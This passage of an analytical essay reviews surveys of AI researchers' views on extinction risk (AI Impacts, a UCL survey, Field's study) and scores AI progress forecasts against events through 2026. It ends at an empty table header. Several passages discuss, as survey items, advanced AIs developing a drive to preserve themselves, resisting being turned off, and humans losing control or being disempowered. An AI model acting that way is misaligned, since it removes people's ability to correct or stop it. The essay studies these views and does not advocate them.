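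Yudkowsky's defenders say he got the timing wrong but his argument never depended on the method used to build AI. His main complaint about neural networks was that nobody could understand them well enough to trust them with great power. His defenders also say the hard part was always getting a machine to care about what people want, and that a machine could understand this perfectly well without caring. They compare his position to confidently predicting that Stockfish, a very strong chess program, will win a game even though you can't predict its moves.

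The complaint about neural networks has held up best. Researchers still can't read a large network's goals from its weights, so the switch from hand-written programs to trained networks made this part of the problem harder. The chess comparison is less convincing, because Stockfish is built to beat its opponent, whereas people disagree about whether a trained network would work against us at all. That may well depend on how its developers trained it. The abstract argument is a good reason to worry about capable machines with the wrong goals, but it can't support a claim as strong as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

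Bostrom had less to retract because *Superintelligence* didn't rely on a particular method or date, but this also made the book less useful to anyone who wanted to know what to build. Yampolskiy argues that most AI researchers are the wrong experts on safety, just as an expert on cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. But safety experts need to know roughly what advanced AI will look like, and in 2008 very few people did. MIRI (2025) says that until about 2022 it focused mainly on technical research into how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe, and that it has since turned to warning people about the danger. It had favoured designs that people could analyse mathematically, but AI companies built other kinds of systems.

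Legg came closest to predicting what happened. In an interview that Slate Star Codex quoted in 2015, he expected a boom in AI around 2020, then a decade of rapid progress, with machines passing human level in the mid-2020s. He thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that. He reasoned partly that computing power would keep growing, which it did. He also expected a lot of help from discoveries about the brain, which today's language models hardly use. He added that many people wouldn't accept that machines had reached human level, and in late 2026 people still disagree about whether they have.

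## 2022 to 2026: do views on AI risk differ between groups of researchers?

In 2016, Etzioni asked AAAI fellows when superintelligence would arrive, but not whether it would be dangerous. Later surveys covered the danger, so they offer a rough test of the claim that academics, or people outside deep learning, are the ones who dismiss AI risk. Academics and company researchers gave nearly the same answers. The claim about people outside deep learning is much harder to test, because hardly anyone has asked researchers which tradition they come from.

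### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2022 it wrote to half of the people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. In 2023 it added ICLR (a deep learning conference), the Journal of Machine Learning Research, and two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. This time it wrote to every author it could find. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 people replied, 15% of those they reached.

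Each person got one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about extinction. The first version asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity, or leave it powerless in a way that was just as lasting and serious. The second asked about the same outcomes, but only if they came from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third was the same as the first, but with a limit of 100 years.

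| Version | Answers in 2023 | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median estimate was 5% among researchers asked about the probability of any AI catastrophe, and 10% among those asked only about a catastrophe from losing control of AI. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control is one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. But the medians exaggerate the difference between the two groups' answers. People tend to answer in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%, and a small shift in the answers can move the median from one to the other. The share who answered 10% or more was 47% in the first group and 51% in the second.

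In another question, everyone had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. The mean for the first extinction question was 16%, though people didn't have to assume there that such machines would exist. People probably gave extinction a lower probability when they also had to assign probabilities to four other outcomes.

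These numbers are therefore rough. A separate 2019 survey of researchers who published at NeurIPS and ICML found a median of only 2% for the worst outcome, while the AI Impacts surveys found 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It would be a mistake to treat 5% as a measurement of the danger, but the answers are evidence against the idea that AI researchers think the danger is negligible. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, as did 48% of those who thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one.

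AI Impacts has also published its 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and sums up their views in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Employers, careers and conferences

Academics and people in industry both gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, and the same median to the worst of the five outcomes. Answers varied more by the region where people took their first degree than by employer, with a median of 10% for Asia and 5% for Europe and North America.

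Grace and colleagues also broke down the answers by seniority:

| Group | Gave the worst outcome at least 5% |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 57.8% |
| More than 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 10 years in their current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in their current field | 48.0% |

The last group is probably the closest match in these figures to people who learned AI from the older textbooks. Someone with 20 years in the field in 2023 had started by 2003, when the standard textbook hardly covered neural networks. This group was somewhat less worried than the rest, but nearly half of its members still gave at least 5%. Some of them will have spent those 20 years working on neural networks, as Hinton did. The paper doesn't give the size of each group, so it's hard to know how much of the gap is due to chance.

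Comparing researchers by conference should give a better test, because AAAI and IJCAI cover more of the field than machine learning conferences do. Grace and colleagues say that people from the four added venues had similar opinions to people from the original two, but their table comparing the two groups covers predicted dates, not risk. The groups' predicted dates for human-level machines differed by about three months. The table's second group is everyone who had not published at NeurIPS or ICML, which mixes general AI researchers from AAAI with deep learning specialists from ICLR.

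A comparison of the groups' views on risk would be useful, and the anonymised answers are public, so someone could make one. The share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, when the survey added new venues. About 58% of the 2023 sample had published at NeurIPS or ICML. If 48% of that group still gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, only about 24% of the other respondents did, which would be a large difference. It's at least as likely that everyone had become a bit less worried, or that the much smaller 2022 sample gave an inaccurate figure.

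### The 85% who didn't reply

Low response rates are normal for surveys like this, but they mean that worried people could be overrepresented among those who reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes and by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, Grace adds that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because of the extinction questions.

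Her best evidence is that respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Since the median is the same without AI safety enthusiasts, they can't be the reason it is 5%.

That doesn't show what the 85% who didn't reply think. For the median of everyone contacted to reach 5%, about 49% of those who didn't reply would have to put the risk at 5% or more, compared with 58% of those who did. A fairly modest difference between the two groups would therefore be enough to bring the median below 5%, but it would take a much bigger one to make concern rare. Even if only one in five of those who didn't reply put the risk at 5% or more, that would still be about a quarter of everyone contacted once the respondents who did so are included.

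### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had questioned Bostrom in Phoenix, read the questions and chose not to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he declined because many questions were written from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at everything will be built, and he thought almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, complaining that the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction.

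Some critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replied that researchers' views on existential risk deserve "at least one survey". She later said that funding for this kind of work had been easy to find, so she had little reason to please anyone.

Dietterich's complaint about the assumption is fair for some of the questions, including the one with five outcomes. But none of the three extinction questions required respondents to assume that such machines will exist, and the median answers to those were just as high or higher. He also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and the survey supports him, since only about 10% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of such machines. Grace mostly accepts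 this. She says the answers are rough guesses, useful mainly for disproving the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

There is also some evidence that guesses like these can change enormously depending on how the question is asked. In a 2023 study of college graduates, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave some people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These people put the risk of extinction from AI almost a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that someone who believes the risk is tiny would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also points out that AI researchers who had thought more about the subject, and so had presumably met other small risks, did not give lower numbers. Both replies are reasonable, but nobody seems to have tried Karger's version of the question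 on AI researchers.

Dietterich's refusal is a small example of the bias Grace was trying to avoid. In 2024 AI Impacts offered people who didn't want to take part a quick way to explain why. Twelve did, and two gave reasons like wanting to stop such surveys from drawing attention to long-term risks.

### "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue against asking researchers for probabilities, because doing so treats them as having special access to the future and hides how much they disagree. In June and July 2024 the group sent survey invitations to 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The survey included the open-ended question "What one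 thing most worries you about AI?"

The researchers sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three for each answer.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Existential risk ranked sixteenth among the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, reports that about the same share of researchers in universities and companies named it. Other answers varied by employer. Company researchers were more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%). More of them also agreed that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which suggests that they were, if anything, the more dismissive group.

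Respondents' main worries varied more with their beliefs about the technology than with their employer. Half thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, was inevitable. About 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't think AGI was inevitable. The latter group was five times as likely to name hype.

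The 3.4% depends partly on how the group defined its categories. One person worried about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, and the group counted this under "disempowerment" (1.0%), not existential risk. Adding that category and alignment gives at most 8.4%, and also adding the categories for superintelligent systems and unspecified safety fears gives at most 12%. That is still a small minority, but it would put the subject near the top of the list.

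The survey also had a lower response rate than AI Impacts'. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The answers they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited. They did not pay anyone to take part.

Even if both surveys are accurate, their results don't necessarily conflict. The same person could tell AI Impacts that the chance of extinction is 5% and tell the London group that misinformation worries them most. They may think misinformation is almost certain to do serious harm and is doing it already, while extinction is unlikely and a long way off. If every AI researcher thought this way, the median for extinction would be 5%, and the share naming it as their main worry would be zero. Similarly, only 4% named privacy, but that doesn't mean the other 96% don't care about it.

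AI Impacts' own survey shows both patterns. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern various problems deserve over the next 30 years, 86% said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe from a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh of 11 problems by the share of researchers expressing extreme concern. The same researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an outcome like extinction.

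People don't usually choose their worries by multiplying probabilities by death tolls, though you could argue that anyone who really believes in a 5% chance of extinction ought to worry about that most. Five percent of eight billion people is 400 million, far more than misinformation is likely to kill. Many respondents may also not hold the 5% very firmly, and may have typed it because someone had asked for a number. The London results suggest that the 5% doesn't guide much of what most researchers do, but they aren't evidence that the risk is low or that researchers think it is zero.

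### Tools and agents

Neither of these surveys provides much information about why researchers disagree. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out by asking 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how much they agreed with nine statements. Most had written NeurIPS papers, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field had attended. About 10% of the people invited took part.

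The answers fell into two clusters. People who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we could simply turn them off and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. Others expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These averages run from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement:

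| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Academics' views were again close to those of people in industry, and both groups were far from the safety researchers. The samples were tiny, though. The safety researchers' averages are all exact sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for example) and the industry averages are all exact fourteenths, so there were probably seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry. The gap of 0.3 between academics and industry could easily be due to chance, but the gap of 1.7 between academics and safety researchers is too big for that, even with only seven people.

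Answers here also depended on how the question was worded. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but reporting only one figure could make respondents seem either worried or dismissive.

Field also asked how well people knew some ideas from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro's argument about self-protection. Seventy percent of the academics had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the ideas better were generally more concerned. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

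Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at 0.23 with rejecting the statement that risks are overstated, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Even that correlation may have other explanations. The sample included people who work on safety, who know the vocabulary because of their job, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field's own experiment counts slightly against the theory. Each participant read a short passage, such as Stuart Russell's case for concern or an ordinary news article about AI, and none of the passages changed participants' views much, though people can learn little about a field in a few minutes of reading.

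The AI Impacts data show a similar pattern. On the extinction questions, the median answer was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the issue and 5% among people who had thought little about it. One table in the paper shows a far bigger gap, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving the worst outcome more than a 10% chance. But another table puts both groups' median for that outcome at 5%. One of the tables must be wrong, because a group in which 71% of people answer above 10% can't have a median of 5%.

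### When worried people choose themselves

Selection can also raise the estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and related fields, for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The question didn't mention AI, so some of the 25% may reflect other disasters, such as nuclear war.

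People who think the risk is negligible don't usually spend their careers on it or travel to meetings about it. This can make estimates among safety researchers much higher than in the field as a whole. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 60 put the risk at 5%, 25 put it at 25% and 15 put it at 50%. Their median is 5% and their mean is about 17%, close to the real answers to AI Impacts' first question. Suppose also that a researcher's chance of moving into safety work is proportional to the risk they see, so somebody at 50% is ten times as likely to move as somebody at 5%. Of those who move, about 18% would put the risk at 5%, 37% at 25% and 45% at 50%. The median among safety researchers would then be 25%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

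An audience can hold even more extreme views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event, using a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' first question. Their median answer was already around 50% before the event started.

Safety researchers may still be right, and some of them may have moved into the field because they looked at the arguments carefully and found them strong. But the level of concern at a meeting of safety researchers is very weak evidence of how strong the arguments are, since concern is why people attend. Ordinary AI research has the opposite selection effect. Somebody who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason not to help build it, so the people who publish at NeurIPS are partly self-selected for thinking that it won't.

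### Research tradition

A university job doesn't predict whether a researcher will dismiss the risk. AI Impacts and the London group both found hardly any difference between academics and people in industry, although they asked in very different ways, and Field's small sample is consistent with their findings. These surveys don't support discounting a researcher's reassurance because it comes from an academic.

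But many academics work on deep learning, so we can't tell from this what people trained in symbolic AI think. The longest-serving researchers in the AI Impacts survey were a little less worried than the rest. This could be because the older tradition makes people dismissive, or because older people are calmer about new technology. Field asked about Markov random fields, explicit probability models related to Pearl's Bayesian networks, and found that safety researchers knew less about them than others did. This is very weak evidence because the sample had only seven or eight safety researchers.

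Researchers who use neural networks every day aren't necessarily worried about AI risk either. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 people who published at computational linguistics conferences, a field where neural networks were by then the main method. Only 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.

Researchers' expectations of the technology seem to matter more. In the London survey, concern was higher among people who thought AGI was inevitable, and Field's safety researchers were more likely than the others to think existing methods could produce it. A researcher's tradition might matter indirectly, through these expectations. Bundy doubted the danger in 2017 largely because he doubted that current methods would lead to general machines, and someone who learned AI from the older textbooks may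 be more likely to share that doubt.

AI Impacts may already have much of the data needed to compare the risk estimates of people who have spent their careers on planning or knowledge representation with those of people who work on neural networks. It asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, though it used the answers to study the pace of progress. The comparison would require enough replies from people in planning and knowledge representation.

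## 2016 to 2026: forecasts of AI progress checked against events

Nobody can yet check the 5% estimate of the chance of extinction, but enough time has passed to check some of researchers' predictions about when AI would pass an exam, drive a truck or solve a famous mathematics problem. If academics misjudge AI because their tradition missed deep learning, their predictions should have been less accurate than those of people at companies.

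### The AAAI survey of 2025

The AAAI polled researchers for its March 2025 report on the future of AI. Of the 475 people who answered, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a company. In the best-known result, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The question covered all current approaches, so the respondents' claim was broader than press accounts suggested. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, for example, presented it as a claim about language models.

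Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about, and slightly over 55% chose reasoning. Of these, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasoned as well as a person. That is about 160 people, or a third of everyone who took part. Most people who chose the theme had a stake in it, since 79% called it relevant to their own research. Thirty-six percent of respondents answered questions about hype, and 79% of them said that the public's view of AI's abilities didn't match reality. AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter that reports this, includes a warning that these people selected themselves.

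AI has since done several things that many of these respondents would probably not have expected. In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, players must work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. In July 2026, AI systems got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI agents had by then also settled more than a dozen open research questions, with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. The Riemann proof followed in November.

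These results refute one sceptical claim, that systems of this type can't do original mathematics. Some experts were still making that claim in the autumn of 2025.

These results weaken the majority view on AGI without refuting it. According to The Decoder, the AAAI report described current systems as bad at long-term planning and causal reasoning, unable to learn continuously, and lacking lasting memory of events. Doing well at ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to plan in a world it has never seen, but not to remember anything the next day. Sceptics can also say that the gains came from new training methods and not from scale. That reply is weaker because companies were already using reinforcement learning on language models when the AAAI asked its question.

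The answers about symbolic techniques can't be tested, because nobody can say what counts as half of a system. For example, Claude found the Riemann proof and Lean checked it. A supporter of symbolic AI could call that an even split, while a supporter of neural networks could say that Lean only checked Claude's work.

Both questions also lacked dates. Of those who answered the question about hype, 59% wanted the community to keep a public list of predictions about AI and check it regularly, though the report's breakdown of that figure adds up to 69%.

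### Milestone dates

In its surveys, AI Impacts did ask researchers when particular tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do the task within a year if it chose to. The next table gives the dates by which researchers in 2016 thought some of these tasks would have an even chance of being feasible. The dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2018 paper on that survey.

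| Task | Date given in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well as a shop assistant | 2022 | Researchers in 2023 still placed it in the future |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | Language models could do this by early 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | No self-driving trucks in service by early 2025, according to AAAI |
| Win the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | In late 2025 the company DeepSeek reported 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student got 90 |

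Four tasks are too few to prove a pattern, but researchers seem to have expected too much from robots and too little from programs that work with text and symbols. They were still too cautious about mathematics in 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked them about 39 tasks. Respondents gave 33 of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Solving a problem like the Riemann hypothesis was among the other six, but AI solved one three years later.

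Grace and colleagues also compared the later surveys with the 2016 one, and found that the predicted dates had moved further into the future for 15 of the 18 tasks they could compare. Part of this shift comes from the method, so not all of it is evidence that AI had disappointed people. The surveys kept every old task on the list, even those that AI could arguably do already, and asked how many years each would take, so respondents in 2022 couldn't give a date that had already passed.

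In 2016 researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By 2022 the date had moved only one year earlier, to 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, it had moved another 13 years earlier, to 2047.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of forecaster and found that all of them had moved their dates earlier in recent years. A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way their own forecast will move, because anyone who expects to choose an earlier date next year already has a reason to choose it now. When every group keeps revising in the same direction, the most likely explanation is that their original dates were all too late.

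The question's wording mattered as much as any of this. In 2023, half of the respondents named the year by which they thought human-level machines had a 50% chance of existing, and their answers put that date 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied a date 34 years away.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, compared experts with skilled forecasters in a 169-person tournament on threats to humanity. The experts specialized in AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics. The forecasters were "superforecasters", who had earned the title with very accurate predictions in earlier contests, mostly about world politics. By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions.

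A common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability that someone gave and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. One question was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given 8.6%. Their score is

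$$(1-0.086)^2=0.835$$

The superforecasters had given 2.3%, which scores 0.955. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would have scored 0.25. If AI had failed, the experts would have scored 0.007 and the superforecasters 0.001, so the superforecasters would have gained very little from being more confident than the experts.

The rule also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is $p$ but writes down $q$. The score they should expect is

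$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

One surprise doesn't make someone a bad forecaster, since things with a probability of 8.6% should happen about one time in 12. But the tournament had three other questions about AI tests, and progress beat expectations on all of them. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

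| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one test than to four. The experts still did clearly better on it.

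The experts may have done better on AI because they knew more about it, or because experts tend to be optimistic about progress in their own field. The tournament's results on climate technology suggest the second explanation. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts forecast more progress than superforecasters in both fields, but their forecasts were the more accurate ones only on AI.

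Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple formulas that predicted either no change or a continuation of the existing trend.

The tournament's organisers had hoped to use these scores to decide whose views on extinction to trust, but they found no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and how worried they were about long-term risks. Only four AI questions had been scored, so this is weak evidence against using a good record of forecasting benchmarks to settle the argument about risk.

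### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's next project is the best available comparison of academics with people in industry. Since June 2025 the institute has asked the same panel for new forecasts about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts who took part in the first three rounds, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, mostly at leading universities. Twenty of the industry group work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute pays experts $2,000 a year to take part and gives prizes for accuracy, which it measures with the Brier score on questions about probabilities.

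Murphy and colleagues took 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress, and compared all six pairs of the four expert groups on each one, for a total of 408 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 32 of them, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 20. The extra dozen are weak evidence of a difference between the groups, because many of the 68 forecasts come from the same people giving several answers to one question, so a single odd result can count more than once.

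So this panel gives no sign that professors expect slower progress than people at companies, but it could have missed a modest difference. In one typical round, 63 computer scientists and 57 people from industry replied. With groups of that size, the test would nearly always detect a gap like the one between experts and superforecasters on driverless taxis, but it would miss a gap half as large more often than not. (The median expert thought driverless taxis would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, and the median superforecaster 8%.)

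The two groups also have a lot in common. The institute sorted people by their current job, so a professor who joined Google last year counts as industry. Among those with citation records, the median person from industry had 9,100 citations and the median computer scientist had 7,100. Only 8% of the experts who replied worked for leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute gave the laboratory employees' answers extra weight to make up for this, which hardly changed the overall results.

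### The disputed question about scenarios

One of the panel's most quoted results came from a badly reported question. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems match or surpass the best people at most things, from winning literary prizes to running companies. The institute announced that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

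But panellists were asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23% for rapid progress while giving it no chance. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its wording after a critic called titotal explained the error.

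Critics also objected that the slowest option was already ambitious. It included AI that could do about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs, and robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists who expected less had no lower option to choose, though the instructions asked only for the best match.

The slow scenario overestimated progress in some areas and underestimated it in others. In that scenario, AI in 2030 would "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems", which was already out of date for mathematics by the middle of 2026. The moderate scenario requires taxis that can drive themselves anywhere a person could, and nobody sells those. A panel that had to pick one scenario today would have to decide whether to give more weight to progress in mathematics or in robotics.

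### A forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems

In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. These are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved. The median expert's estimate was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, 14 months after the survey closed.

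If the proof counts, the 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81. Computer scientists, people in industry, superforecasters and the public all gave similar answers, so no group deserves much credit for predicting it.

The median answers, 10% by the end of 2027 and 20% by the end of 2030, are close to what an expert would get by assuming that AI wouldn't speed mathematicians up but would get a share of the credit for whatever they solved. Mathematicians had solved one of the problems in the 25 years since the prize began, or 4% a year. At that rate, the chance that somebody would solve another was about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030.

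The experts' written reasons are more informative than the numbers. Many pessimists thought a solution would need "deep conceptual breakthroughs" or completely new kinds of AI, and several suggested combining neural networks with symbolic methods. One quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about these problems. Most of the optimists thought gradual improvements to language models would be enough, especially with tools like Lean and help from mathematicians. That is a good description of what happened. The pessimists who suggested symbolic methods can also cite Lean, but it already existed, and the optimists had included it in their forecast.

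Some pessimists had a procedural reason. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require that at least two years pass after a solution is published and that mathematicians generally accept it, so nobody can win the prize for the Riemann hypothesis before late 2028. A panellist who gave a low number for 2027 because of this rule wasn't necessarily wrong about AI, and the forecast may officially turn out to be right if the question depends on the prize itself.

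Forecasters elsewhere were not much better prepared. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) is a question on the prediction site Metaculus, and in November 2025 its 230 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance. A stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (Metaculus, 2024), requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result. In June 2026 its median answer was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. The Riemann proof probably doesn't meet the stricter question's requirements, because Alpöge guided Claude through part of it.

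### Faster than the panel expected

The panel was also too cautious about programming. Late in 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. GPT-5.2 solved five problems and the earlier leaders had solved one each, but the set had only 15, so luck on a single problem could raise a score by almost seven points.

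A forecast for the end of 2026 nearly came true that spring, while the panel's survey was still open. METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median member of the public expected 3. On 8 May METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos.

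Not all forecasters have underestimated AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress, helped run a survey of forecasts for 2025 that was open to anyone. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. People who follow AI closely enough to fill in such a survey for fun probably expect more from AI than most professors do.

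The panel has started to raise its forecasts of AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) repeats a first-round question about how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. The scale runs from 5, comparable to a leading brand of windscreen wiper, to 10, comparable to the rise of humans, with electricity and the car at 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases were small, given that results had kept exceeding the panel's forecasts for nine months.

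The same survey, taken before the Riemann proof, asked about AGI, defined as an affordable system that does better than nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 was therefore only 40% (half of 80%), and it reaches 50% in about 2057, though newspapers could easily report the result as "experts expect AGI by 2050". On the same condition, the superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date, 2047, although they had been more cautious than the experts on most questions.

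### Predictions by named people

The heads of AI companies have mostly predicted faster progress than the panel. Forecasting Research Institute collected some of their statements when it launched the project:

| Who and when | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
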